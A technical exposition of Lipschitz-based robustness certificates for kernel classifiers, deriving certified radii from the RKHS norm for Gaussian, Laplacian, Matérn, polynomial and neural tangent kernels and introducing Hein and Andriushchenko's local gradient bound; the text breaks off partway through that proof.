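# Lipschitz bounds and certified margins for kernel classifiers

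## Kernel classifiers and what a robustness certificate says

A kernel classifier assigns an input to a class by comparing it with stored training examples. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the similarities between the new input and the training examples. Support vector machines are the best-known example. A robustness certificate for such a classifier is a distance, computed for a particular input, within which no change to that input can alter the predicted class.

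Such guarantees are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a model get them wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the systematic study of the problem to Biggio and co-authors, who evaded support vector machines as well as neural networks, and to Szegedy and co-authors, who independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers.

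An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a vector δ, of size at most ε, for which the classifier gives x + δ a different class from x. Size is measured by a norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The two can differ a lot. For example, adding 0.01 to each of the 784 pixels of a small image is a perturbation of size 0.01 in ℓ∞ and 0.28 in ℓ2.

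Ideally, we would compute the minimal perturbation at x, the smallest ‖δ‖ that changes the decision. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) formulates this as minimising ‖δ‖ subject to two constraints: some other class must score at least as high as the original one at x + δ, and x + δ must be a legal input (for example, with pixel values between 0 and 1). The problem is typically non-convex, and for most nonlinear classifiers nobody can solve it exactly with a reasonable amount of computation, so in practice people bound the minimal perturbation instead.

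### Bounds from two sides

An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. If the attack succeeds, the size of the perturbation it finds, called the attack radius, is an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a failed attack at radius ε does not show that the model is safe at ε, since a better search might have succeeded.

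Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, estimated minimal perturbations this way for 388 test images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They ran a standard gradient-based attack at different budgets and used bisection to search for the smallest one that succeeded, lowering the budget after a success and raising it after a failure. An attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists within the budget, so the true distance to the decision boundary may be shorter than the estimate.

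A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the decision. That size, the certified radius, is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation, while an attack gives an upper bound. The ratio of attack radius to certified radius measures how much remains unknown. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports certified radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than attack radii on handwritten digits, for neural networks with ordinary or adversarial training. A ratio of 5 could mean that the attack missed a much smaller perturbation or that the proof gives a loose bound, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

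Certified accuracy, the usual summary over a test set, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε. The true share of inputs that are both correct and robust at ε is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "certification gap" for the correctly classified inputs that are neither certified nor successfully attacked at ε.

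A robustness certificate shows that a prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at x stays confidently wrong throughout the certified ball. A small certified radius is weak evidence of fragility, because a model can be robust even if nobody has a good way to prove it.

### Kernels, features and the norm

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) that is positive semidefinite, meaning that Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is never negative for any finite set of inputs x_i and any real numbers c_i. These are exactly the functions that can be written as inner products of feature vectors, k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where φ maps inputs into a vector space that may have infinite dimension. For the kernel ⟨x, x′⟩² on the plane, φ(x) lists the products x₁x₁, x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₂x₂. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x−x′‖²) has an infinite-dimensional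 feature space. It equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and a larger γ makes it fall faster.

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, build the feature space out of the kernel itself. Let φ(x) be the function k(x, ·), that is, similarity to x as a function of the other argument. Form every finite weighted sum

f = Σ α_i k(x_i, ·)

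and define the inner product of k(x, ·) and k(x′, ·) to be k(x, x′), extending it to sums term by term. After adding the limits of convergent sequences, one has the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of k. The name comes from what happens on taking the inner product of f with a feature vector:

⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) = f(x).

The reproducing property means that evaluating f at x is the same as taking the inner product of f with φ(x), so a classifier that is highly nonlinear in the input space is linear in the feature space.

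The RKHS norm ‖f‖ is the length of f in this space. For a finite sum, ‖f‖² = αᵀKα. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes the norm as a measure of both magnitude and smoothness, large when f takes large values or changes quickly. For example, suppose k(x, x) = 1 and we want f(x₁) = 1 and f(x₂) = −1. If the points are moderately similar, with k(x₁, x₂) = 0.5, the smallest-norm solution has weights 2 and −2 and norm 2. If they are nearly identical, with k(x₁, x₂) = 0.98, f must be steeper to separate them, so the weights become 50 and −50 and the norm rises to 10.

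Searching an infinite-dimensional space for a classifier sounds hopeless, but the representer theorem removes the difficulty. Whenever training minimises a loss on n training points plus an increasing penalty on ‖f‖, the solution is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x_i, ·), and only the weights α remain to be found. The common methods differ in the loss:

- A support vector machine uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and finds α by solving a quadratic program in which many weights often come out as zero.
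- Kernel ridge regression uses squared error on the labels and gets α from one linear system, (K + λI)α = y, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Kernel logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) and adjusts α step by step, since no closed formula exists.

Whichever training method is used, the weights and the kernel matrix are known once training ends, so αᵀKα can be computed directly, without search or estimation. The computation can be large, since 60,000 training points give a matrix of 3.6 billion entries. Support vector machines usually add a constant offset b to the score. This offset does not enter the norm, and the next step uses only the difference between the scores at two inputs, where b cancels.

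### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works over the whole input space. A local Lipschitz constant covers only a ball around one point and is never larger than the global one. If f is differentiable, each constant equals the largest gradient norm over its domain. The gradient norm is ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations and ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries) for ℓ∞ perturbations.

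Take a binary classifier that predicts the sign of f(x). Its margin at x is |f(x)|. To change the decision, a perturbation has to bring the score to zero or past it, so the score must move by at least |f(x)|. A perturbation δ can move it by at most L‖δ‖. Hence L‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)| for any δ that succeeds, and

certified radius = margin / Lipschitz constant.

The argument holds however the attacker finds δ. A large margin means little by itself, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

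Any upper bound on L can replace L, but a looser bound certifies a smaller radius. A local Lipschitz constant can give a larger radius, but if it holds only inside a ball of radius R, it cannot certify anything beyond R. Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 guarantee uses a local constant.

The looseness that each substitution adds has to be measured. For neural networks, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, compared four quantities in increasing order: the margin divided by a computable bound on L, the margin divided by the true global constant, the margin divided by the local constant, and the smallest adversarial perturbation. For a network without special training, they estimated that successive quantities grew by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82, or about 82 in all. By far the largest factor came from using a bound in place of the true global constant. Using the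 global constant instead of the local one made only a 13 percent difference. These are estimates, since the true constants were out of reach and the last quantity came from an attack, but they suggest checking the bound on the global constant first when a certificate seems too small.

With more than two classes there is one score function per class, and the prediction is the class c with the highest score. The decision changes when some rival j catches up, that is, when the difference f_c − f_j reaches zero. Each difference is a binary problem of the kind just solved, so the certified radius is the smallest value over all rivals j of

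(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_cj,

where L_cj is the Lipschitz constant of the difference. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses this form. The rival with the second-highest score need not be the one that sets the radius, because a lower-scoring class may be able to catch up faster.

A coarser version uses a single Lipschitz constant L for the whole vector of scores and certifies an ℓ2 radius of margin / (√2 L). The √2 appears because the difference between two scores is the inner product of the score vector with a vector of length √2, which has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the rule for general p-norms.

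Using a single Lipschitz constant for all the scores can certify a much smaller radius than bounding each difference f_c − f_j separately. Suppose two classes on the real line have scores 101x and 100x. At x = 1 the margin is 1. The difference between the scores is x, which has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified radius is 1, the exact distance to the decision boundary. The single-constant rule divides the margin by 201 and certifies only about 0.005, because it includes the steepness common to both scores, which cannot change which score is larger. The differences are easy to bound for kernel classifiers whose classes all share a kernel, because f_c − f_j is then a weighted sum of the functions k(x_i, ·), with weights α_ic − α_ij, and its norm can be computed in the usual way.

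### The linear case, and where it stops

For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so the global and local Lipschitz constants coincide and the rule is exact. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 at the point (3, 1). Its gradient is (3, 4), with ℓ2 norm 5, so the certified radius is 8/5 = 1.6. A step of length 1.6 against the gradient reaches (2.04, −0.28), where the score is zero, so the certified radius equals the size of the minimal perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the bound uses the gradient's ℓ1 norm, 3 + 4 = 7, and the radius is 8/7, about 1.14.

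A suboptimal attack that changes only x₂ has to move it by 2 before the score reaches zero. Its attack radius is 2, while the certified radius is 1.6, and this gap is due entirely to the attack. Limits on the input can also create a gap by making the certified radius too conservative. If x₂ cannot be negative, the point (2.04, −0.28) is not allowed, and the nearest allowed point on the boundary is (5/3, 0), about 1.67 away. The radius of 1.6 is still valid, but it is no longer the largest possible.

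When the kernel is nonlinear, the gradient varies with the input, so its value at x cannot be used in place of a Lipschitz constant. For example, f(x) = exp(−x²) − 0.5 is a single Gaussian bump on the real line, shifted down by 0.5. At x = 0 the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, so dividing the margin by the gradient would certify an infinite radius, but the decision flips at a distance of about 0.83. The steepest slope anywhere on the curve is about 0.86, and dividing by that gives a valid radius of 0.58. The steepest slope is easy to find with calculus in one dimension, but with thousands of overlapping bumps of both signs in 784 dimensions, finding it is a non-convex search much like the one the certificate was meant to avoid.

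Yadav and colleagues offer no guarantees for the kernel machines they attacked and list kernel-specific bounds as future work, but Hein and Andriushchenko had derived one nine years earlier, and the RKHS norm supplies much of another. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, records the classical result that ‖f‖ is always a Lipschitz constant of f when the distance between two inputs is measured between their feature vectors, as ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖. An attacker's budget, however, is in pixels, and this kernel distance need not correspond to the distance between the inputs themselves. The bound that replaces the gradient norm therefore multiplies ‖f‖, which can be computed from αᵀKα, by the furthest a feature vector can move per unit of input movement. This second factor depends only on the kernel, and *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026)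 derives an exact formula that covers a broad class of kernels, including the Gaussian.

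## The closed-form certificate from the RKHS norm

The reproducing property makes the bound a two-line calculation. Since f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ at every input, the difference between two scores is a single inner product,

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, φ(x) − φ(x′)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

The last factor is the kernel distance between x and x′. Computing it takes only three kernel values, because multiplying out the square gives

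‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

For a single input x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖√k(x, x). Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe this as a rather loose bound on an unknown function. For a known classifier, it gives a convenient scale for the margin. When k(x, x) = 1, the normalised margin m = |f(x)|/‖f‖ lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying f by a nonzero constant leaves it unchanged.

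### Three radii for the Gaussian kernel

For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1 and k(x, x′) = exp(−γr²), where r is the Euclidean distance between the inputs. The squared kernel distance is therefore 2(1 − exp(−γr²)). It is approximately 2γr² for nearby inputs and approaches 2 as r grows, so any two inputs are less than √2 apart in feature space.

Because 1 − exp(−t) is at most t, the kernel distance is at most √(2γ) r. That makes √(2γ)‖f‖ a global Lipschitz constant of f, and dividing the margin by it gives the linear radius:

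m / √(2γ).

This calculation ignores the levelling off. Keeping the exact kernel distance, a perturbation can change the decision only if √(2(1 − exp(−γr²))) ≥ m. Solving for r gives the inverted radius, which is always a little larger:

√(−ln(1 − m²/2) / γ).

There is one more improvement to make, and it comes from geometry. Since k(x, x) = 1, every feature vector has length 1, so all of them lie on a sphere. The decision boundary in feature space is the flat set of vectors at right angles to f, and φ(x) is at distance m from it. But the nearest point of that flat set has length √(1 − m²), which is less than 1, so it lies inside the sphere and no input maps to it. To reach the boundary at a point that could be a feature vector, φ(x) has to turn through an angle of at least arcsin m. The cosine of the angle between φ(x) and φ(x′) is k(x, x′), so the decision cannot change while k(x, x′) >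 √(1 − m²). For the Gaussian kernel this gives the angular radius:

√(−ln(1 − m²) / (2γ)).

With γ = 0.02, √(2γ) is 0.2 and the three formulas give:

| m | Linear | Inverted | Angular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.58 | 2.68 |
| 0.9 | 4.50 | 5.10 | 6.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 5.80 | 9.90 |

For small m, the angular radius exceeds the linear one by a factor of about 1 + m²/4, or 0.06 percent at m = 0.05, so the choice of formula matters only for inputs with a large normalised margin. At m = 1, the linear and inverted radii are 5 and 5.89, while the angular radius is infinite. The infinite radius is correct because m = 1 only when f is a multiple of k(x, ·), and a Gaussian never changes sign.

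In the linear formula, a wider bandwidth (a smaller γ) gives a larger radius for a fixed m, but m also depends on γ. For two training points 5 apart, the smallest-norm function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has its decision boundary halfway between them, 2.5 from each. As γ falls from 0.1 to 0.02 to 0.002, the normalised margin at either point falls from 0.68 to 0.44 to 0.16, but the angular radius rises from 1.75 to 2.34 to 2.48, approaching the exact distance of 2.5.

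For three points spaced 5 apart on a line, with alternating labels, the same values of γ give radii of 1.33, 1.37 and 0.55. A very wide kernel can fit the alternating labels only with large weights that nearly cancel. These weights increase the norm by more than the wider bandwidth can offset, so the radius shrinks. A normalised margin of 0.16 therefore can't be judged without knowing γ and the data.

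### Why the angular radius cannot be improved

Suppose we know only the kernel, the score f(x) > 0 and the norm ‖f‖. How low could the score be at some other input x′? Write k for k(x, x′), and split both f and φ(x′) into a part along φ(x) and a part at right angles to it:

f = f(x) φ(x) + g, with ‖g‖² = ‖f‖² − f(x)²,

φ(x′) = k φ(x) + ψ, with ‖ψ‖² = 1 − k².

The cross terms vanish in the inner product, which leaves f(x′) = f(x)k + ⟨g, ψ⟩. By Cauchy–Schwarz again,

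f(x′) ≥ f(x)k − √((1 − k²)(‖f‖² − f(x)²)).

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives k² = 1 − m², which determines the angular radius. The inequality becomes an equality when g points opposite to ψ. The function that achieves equality is a weighted sum of k(x, ·) and k(x′, ·), so it belongs to the RKHS. For any x′ beyond the angular radius, in any direction, this function has the same score at x and the same norm as f but assigns x′ to the other class. A certificate that uses only f(x) and ‖f‖ must also hold for this function, so it cannot certify a larger radius.

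For example, if γ = 0.02 and x′ is at distance 2.68 from x, then k(x, x′) = 0.866. The function 4k(x, ·) − 3.46k(x′, ·) has score 1 at x, score 0 at x′ and norm 2. Its normalised margin at x is 0.5, which gives a certified radius of 2.68. The certificate is exact for this classifier because the decision boundary passes through x′.

The lower bound on f(x′) is a special case of an earlier result. In *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020) study how to reconstruct an unknown function from measurements, with the control of physical systems in mind. Given exact values of the function at several points and an upper limit Γ on its norm, they show that its value at a new point differs from that of the smallest-norm interpolant s by at most P√(Γ² − ‖s‖²). P, the power function, measures how far the new point's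 feature vector lies from the span of the others. With one data point, s(x′) = f(x)k, ‖s‖ = f(x) and P = √(1 − k²), which gives the formula above. Scharnhorst and colleagues extend the analysis to noisy measurements, turn the search for the highest and lowest possible values into a finite convex program, and prove that some function in the RKHS attains each extreme. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) credits them with the optimal pointwise bounds.

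In that literature, the true function's norm is the least certain quantity. Scharnhorst and colleagues point out that without a limit on the norm, no finite set of measurements constrains the function anywhere else, because for any value at a new point, some function in the RKHS fits the data and takes that value. An interpolant's norm is only a lower bound on the true norm, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates an upper bound from samples. A trained classifier's norm, by contrast, can be computed exactly as √(αᵀKα).

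The certificate is optimal only for the information it uses, and we know far more than that about a trained classifier. Maddalena and colleagues show that adding a known value never widens the interval of possible scores at x′. If we add the scores at all the training points, the interpolant is f itself, the square root vanishes, and the bound is f(x′). But then we have to search for the nearest x′ with a score of zero, which is the non-convex problem the certificate was supposed to avoid. The angular radius uses the least information but needs no search.

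Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. They object that a global Lipschitz constant reflects only the sharp transitions, so it underestimates robustness in the flat regions, where most inputs should lie. The same objection applies to the RKHS norm, because it depends on all of f, including steep parts far from x.

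### Classifiers with an offset

For a classifier that predicts the sign of f(x) + b, the linear and inverted radii still hold with m = |f(x) + b|/‖f‖, because b cancels in score differences. Here m can exceed 1. If m reaches √2, no perturbation can change the decision, because the kernel distance is always less than √2.

The angular formula does not apply directly when the bias b is nonzero, because the feature vectors of points on the boundary are no longer orthogonal to f. For example, with γ = 0.02, ‖f‖ = 2 and f(x) = b = 0.5, the total score is 1 and m = 0.5. The angular formula then gives a radius of 2.68. This certificate is false, because for some function with the same norm and the same value at x, the total score changes sign at a distance of 2.58.

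The correct version keeps f(x) and b apart. Let a = f(x)/‖f‖ and t = −b/‖f‖. For an input with a positive score, the decision cannot change while

k(x, x′) > at + √((1 − a²)(1 − t²)).

If k* is the right-hand side, the certified radius for the Gaussian kernel is √(−ln k*/γ), or infinity if k* ≤ 0. The radius is also infinite if t < −1, because f never falls below −‖f‖ and so cannot reach t‖f‖. With b = 0 the condition reduces to the earlier one. With f(x) = 1.5, b = −0.5 and a norm of 2, the total score is again 1 and the radius is 3.07.

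For the function exp(−x²) − 0.5 at x = 0, the same formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. Here ‖f‖ = 1, a = 1 and t = 0.5, so k* = 0.5 and the radius is √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83. Dividing the margin by the steepest slope of the curve gave 0.58, and the inverted radius is only 0.37.

The inverted radius is the largest radius that can be certified from the total score and the norm without knowing the offset. Among all ways to divide a given score between function and offset, f(x) = b gives the smallest correct radius, which equals the inverted one.

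### What the smoothness of the kernel contributes

The linear radius exists because the Gaussian kernel is flat at its peak. As the distance r between x and x′ shrinks, 1 − k(x, x′) shrinks like r², so the kernel distance, which is proportional to its square root, shrinks like r. Many kernels lack this property, and for them a small norm gives a much weaker guarantee.

Fiedler works out what follows from the weaker assumption that the kernel is Lipschitz in each argument with constant L. Write the squared kernel distance as

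[k(x, x) − k(x′, x)] + [k(x′, x′) − k(x, x′)].

Each bracket is at most Lr, so the kernel distance is at most √(2Lr) and

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √(2L) ‖f‖ √r.

A function with a bound of this form is ½-Hölder. For small steps, the square root makes this bound much weaker than a Lipschitz bound. With a constant of 1, a step of 0.0001 could change the score by 0.01. The certified radius is m²/(2L), so halving the normalised margin m cuts the radius to a quarter. For the Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.02, whose steepest slope is 0.121, this general result gives a radius of only 0.010 at m = 0.05. Using the fact that the kernel is flat at its peak raises the radius to 0.25.

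The Laplacian kernel exp(−r/σ) has a cusp at r = 0 instead of a flat peak. Its L is 1/σ, and the radius is about σm²/2. With σ = 5, which matches the length scale of a Gaussian with γ = 0.02, the radius at m = 0.05 is 0.006, about forty times smaller than the Gaussian radius. At m = 0.5 the ratio is smaller, since the angular condition gives 0.72 for the Laplacian kernel and 2.68 for the Gaussian. A better proof would not enlarge the Laplacian radius, because the optimality argument used only k(x, x) = 1 and so holds for this kernel too. The RKHS contains functions with m = 0.05 at x that change sign 0.006 away.

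*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) lists bounds on the kernel distance for several common kernels. Its Laplacian kernel uses the ℓ1 distance instead of the Euclidean distance. In n dimensions the ℓ1 distance can be up to √n times the Euclidean distance, so the guaranteed radius is smaller by another factor of √n.

The Matérn kernels interpolate between the Laplacian and Gaussian kernels, with a parameter ν that sets their smoothness. Setting ν = 1/2 gives the Laplacian kernel with Euclidean distance, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν grows. For ν above 1, expanding the kernel around its peak gives a Lipschitz constant of √(ν/(ν − 1)) ‖f‖/σ. For ν of 1 or less, no such constant exists. The two most common choices are ν = 3/2 and ν = 5/2. The table compares the four kernels at m = 0.05 and σ = 5.

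| Kernel | Guaranteed change in score over a distance r | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | at most ‖f‖ r/σ | 0.25 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | at most 1.29 ‖f‖ r/σ | 0.19 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | at most 1.73 ‖f‖ r/σ | 0.14 |
| Laplacian | at most ‖f‖ √(2r/σ) | 0.006 |

Extra smoothness makes little difference once the kernel has a flat peak, and the big drop comes when the peak is a cusp. The comparison holds m fixed, but training on the same task with different kernels would give different values of m.

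Fiedler also shows how to construct kernels whose RKHS functions are all Lipschitz. Each input is described by a family of features that are Lipschitz with constant L, and k(x, x′) is the average product of the features of x and x′. The squared kernel distance is then an average of squared feature differences, each at most L²‖x − x′‖², so every f in the RKHS has Lipschitz constant at most L‖f‖. For example, the features can be exp(−‖x − z‖/σ) for random landmark points z. This gives a Lipschitz bound of ‖f‖/σ, whereas using the same cusped function as the kernel gave only a ½-Hölder guarantee. However, k(x, x) is now the average of exp(−2‖x − z‖/σ), which may be far below 1. Since |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖√k(x, x), the ratio of score to norm may then be small.

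### Polynomial, inverse and neural tangent kernels

The polynomial kernel (γ⟨x, x′⟩ + 1)^p with p above 1 has no global constant, because the kernel distance grows faster than the input distance as inputs get longer. On a ball of radius R a constant does exist, but the one in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* is too small. For γ = 1, p = 2 and R = 1 it comes to 1.41. The one-dimensional inputs 1 and 0.9 have a kernel distance of 0.237, which is 2.37 times the distance between them. Differentiating the feature map gives the correct constant for p of at least 2,

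√(pγ(1 + γR²)^(p−2) (1 + pγR²)),

which is 2.45 in this case. The resulting certificate is valid only as long as the perturbed input stays inside the ball.

The list's constant for the Gaussian kernel can also make the certified radius smaller than necessary. It is the larger of √(2γ) and 1, because the robust-training theorem that uses it requires a slope of at least 1. A certificate has no such requirement and can use √(2γ) alone. With γ = 0.02 and m = 0.05, keeping the minimum of 1 would cut the radius from 0.25 to 0.05. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) repeat the constant with this minimum in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*.

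Cranko and colleagues also use the inverse kernel 1/(2 − ⟨x, x′⟩) on inputs of length at most 1, with a constant of 1. That value is correct only when all inputs have length exactly 1. If shorter inputs are allowed, the constant is √3. For example, the one-dimensional inputs 1 and 0.9 have a kernel distance of 0.149, which is 1.49 times their separation. An attacker who changes pixels usually changes the length of the input, so √3 is the safe constant.

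Polynomial and inverse kernels do not satisfy k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, but the angular argument still works for a classifier without offset. The sign of ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ depends only on the direction of φ(x), so rescaling every feature vector to length 1 does not change it. After rescaling, k(x, x′) in the condition k(x, x′) > √(1 − m²) becomes k(x, x′)/√(k(x, x)k(x′, x′)), and m becomes |f(x)|/(‖f‖√k(x, x)).

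A very wide neural network trained by gradient descent can behave like a kernel method, because its weights can stay very close to their starting values. The feature map then sends each input to the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, and the inner product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that for two-layer networks with the ReLU activation max(0, u), this feature map is not Lipschitz, even for inputs of length 1. The RKHS therefore contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants.

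The cause is the on–off behaviour of ReLU units. The gradient with respect to a first-layer weight is zero while the unit is off and jumps when it switches on. The gradients at two nearby inputs therefore differ by a jump for each unit that is on for one input and off for the other. The share of such units is proportional to the angle between the inputs, so the squared kernel distance shrinks like r, as it does for the Laplacian kernel.

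For an input of length 1, Bietti and Mairal bound the kernel distance to another input at distance r by √r + 2r. If |f(x)| is 0.05‖f‖, this bound certifies a radius of about 0.002. Training only the last layer removes the jumping features and gives the feature map a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the same ratio of score to norm certifies a radius of 0.05. The feature map is also Lipschitz on inputs of length 1 if the activation function is smooth.

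The full tangent kernel is rougher, but its RKHS is larger. Bietti and Mairal show that a suitable function on the sphere needs one fewer bounded derivative to belong to this RKHS than to the last-layer space. They present this as a trade-off between smoothness and approximation. They also caution that a finite-width network does not belong to this RKHS, so a certificate for the kernel machine does not transfer to the network it approximates.

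### The norm or the coefficients

A trained classifier also offers a cruder route to a Lipschitz constant, which is to add up the steepest slopes of its bumps. The slope of exp(−γr²) is steepest at r = 1/√(2γ), where it equals √(2γ/e). A weighted sum of Gaussians therefore has Lipschitz constant at most

√(2γ/e) Σ|α_i|.

The coefficient bound requires only the weights, not the kernel matrix. The norm bound is √(2γ)‖f‖, so the coefficient bound is smaller only when Σ|α_i| is below about 1.65‖f‖. This holds for a single bump and for a group of overlapping bumps with the same sign. Since the Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, ‖f‖ is at most Σ|α_i|, so the norm bound is at most about 1.65 times the coefficient bound.

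The coefficient bound, however, can exceed the norm bound by any factor. For n well-separated bumps of equal weight, Σ|α_i| is √n times the norm, so with 10,000 bumps the coefficient bound is about 61 times the norm bound. Summing absolute values also ignores cancellation. For example, two nearly identical training points with weights 50 and −50 produce a function of norm 10, but the coefficient bound adds the steepest slopes of the two bumps and is six times the norm bound. Both bounds are valid, so it makes sense to compute both and use the smaller.

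The coefficient bound is more useful for rough kernels. Functions of a given norm in the RKHS of the Laplacian kernel have no common Lipschitz constant, but any finite sum of Laplacian kernel functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most Σ|α_i|/σ. The resulting radius, σ|f(x)|/Σ|α_i|, is larger than σm²/2 whenever Σ|α_i| is less than 2/m times the RKHS norm of f. At m = 0.05, this threshold is 40 times the norm.

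The gap between the norm bound and the true Lipschitz constant depends on the function. No factor smaller than √(2γ) works for the whole Gaussian RKHS, because the normalised difference of two feature vectors has norm 1 and a slope that approaches √(2γ) as the vectors get closer. A particular classifier may be much flatter than the bound allows. Fiedler expects the bound to exceed the true constant for a generic function, but leaves open by how much.

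Cranko and colleagues compared the norm bound with a spectral bound computed from the derivatives of f, using 100 random functions. Each function was a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images of handwritten digits, with weights between −2 and 2 and the bandwidth set to the median distance between images. The norm bound was markedly larger than the spectral bound, and the gap narrowed as the bandwidth grew. Because the weights were random, the experiment gives little evidence of how large the excess is after training. On real image classifiers, though, the certified radii fall far short of the attack radii.

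### Several classes and pixel-wise perturbations

With several classes, the certified radius is again the smallest over all rivals j of the predicted class c. The normalised margin against j is

m_cj = (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖f_c − f_j‖.

If the classes have offsets, b_c − b_j replaces b. The pairwise norms take little computation even with many classes, because G = AᵀKA, where the columns of A are the classes' weight vectors, only has to be computed once. Every norm then follows from ‖f_c − f_j‖² = G_cc + G_jj − 2G_cj. For ten classes, G is a 10 × 10 matrix.

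Using ‖f_c‖ + ‖f_j‖ in place of ‖f_c − f_j‖ is also valid, but it is looser because it includes the part the two scores share, which cancels in the difference. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, penalise the sum ‖f_1‖² + … + ‖f_K‖² over all K classes. Keeping this sum small controls every pairwise norm, since ‖f_c − f_j‖ is at most √2 times the square root of the sum, but using that bound would give an even looser certificate.

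Everything so far concerns ℓ2 perturbations. If an attacker can change each of d coordinates by up to ε, the perturbation has Euclidean length at most √d ε. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, √d is 28. For CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 values each, it is about 55. With pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009 on MNIST, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 it becomes 0.0045, about one step.

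For the Gaussian kernel, we cannot avoid dividing by √d if we know only f(x) and the RKHS norm. The boundary of the worst-case function from the optimality argument can lie in any direction from x, including the one that changes every pixel by the same amount. A change of ε to every pixel has Euclidean length √d ε.

A classifier may tolerate larger ℓ∞ perturbations than this certificate guarantees. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the relevant gradient norm is the ℓ1 norm, which reaches √d times the ℓ2 norm only if every coordinate influences the score equally. If only 100 of the 784 pixels influence the score, all equally, the ratio is 10 instead of 28, so dividing by 28 makes the certificate 2.8 times smaller than necessary.

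## The local gradient bound of Hein and Andriushchenko

The norm certificate uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole input space. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko bounded the gradient only in a ball around the input they wanted to certify. They presented the result as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs, and a reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published it, agreed as far as they knew. The same conference also considered *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2017), which computes lower bounds for neural networks layer by layer, so it is not clear which result came first. A reviewer of that paper complained that its bounds were several orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest perturbations an attack could find.

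### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the predicted class at x and j a rival. Write L_j(R) for the largest value of ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖ over all points y within distance R of x, which is the local Lipschitz constant of the score difference on that ball. If the scores have continuous gradients, Theorem 2.1 of the paper certifies the radius

max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j(R) }.

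The proof follows the score difference g = f_c − f_j along the straight line from x to x + δ. Suppose that ‖δ‖ ≤ R and that the rival has caught up at x + δ, so g(x + δ) ≤ 0. Then g has fallen by at least g(x) along the way, and the total fall is the integral of the slope:

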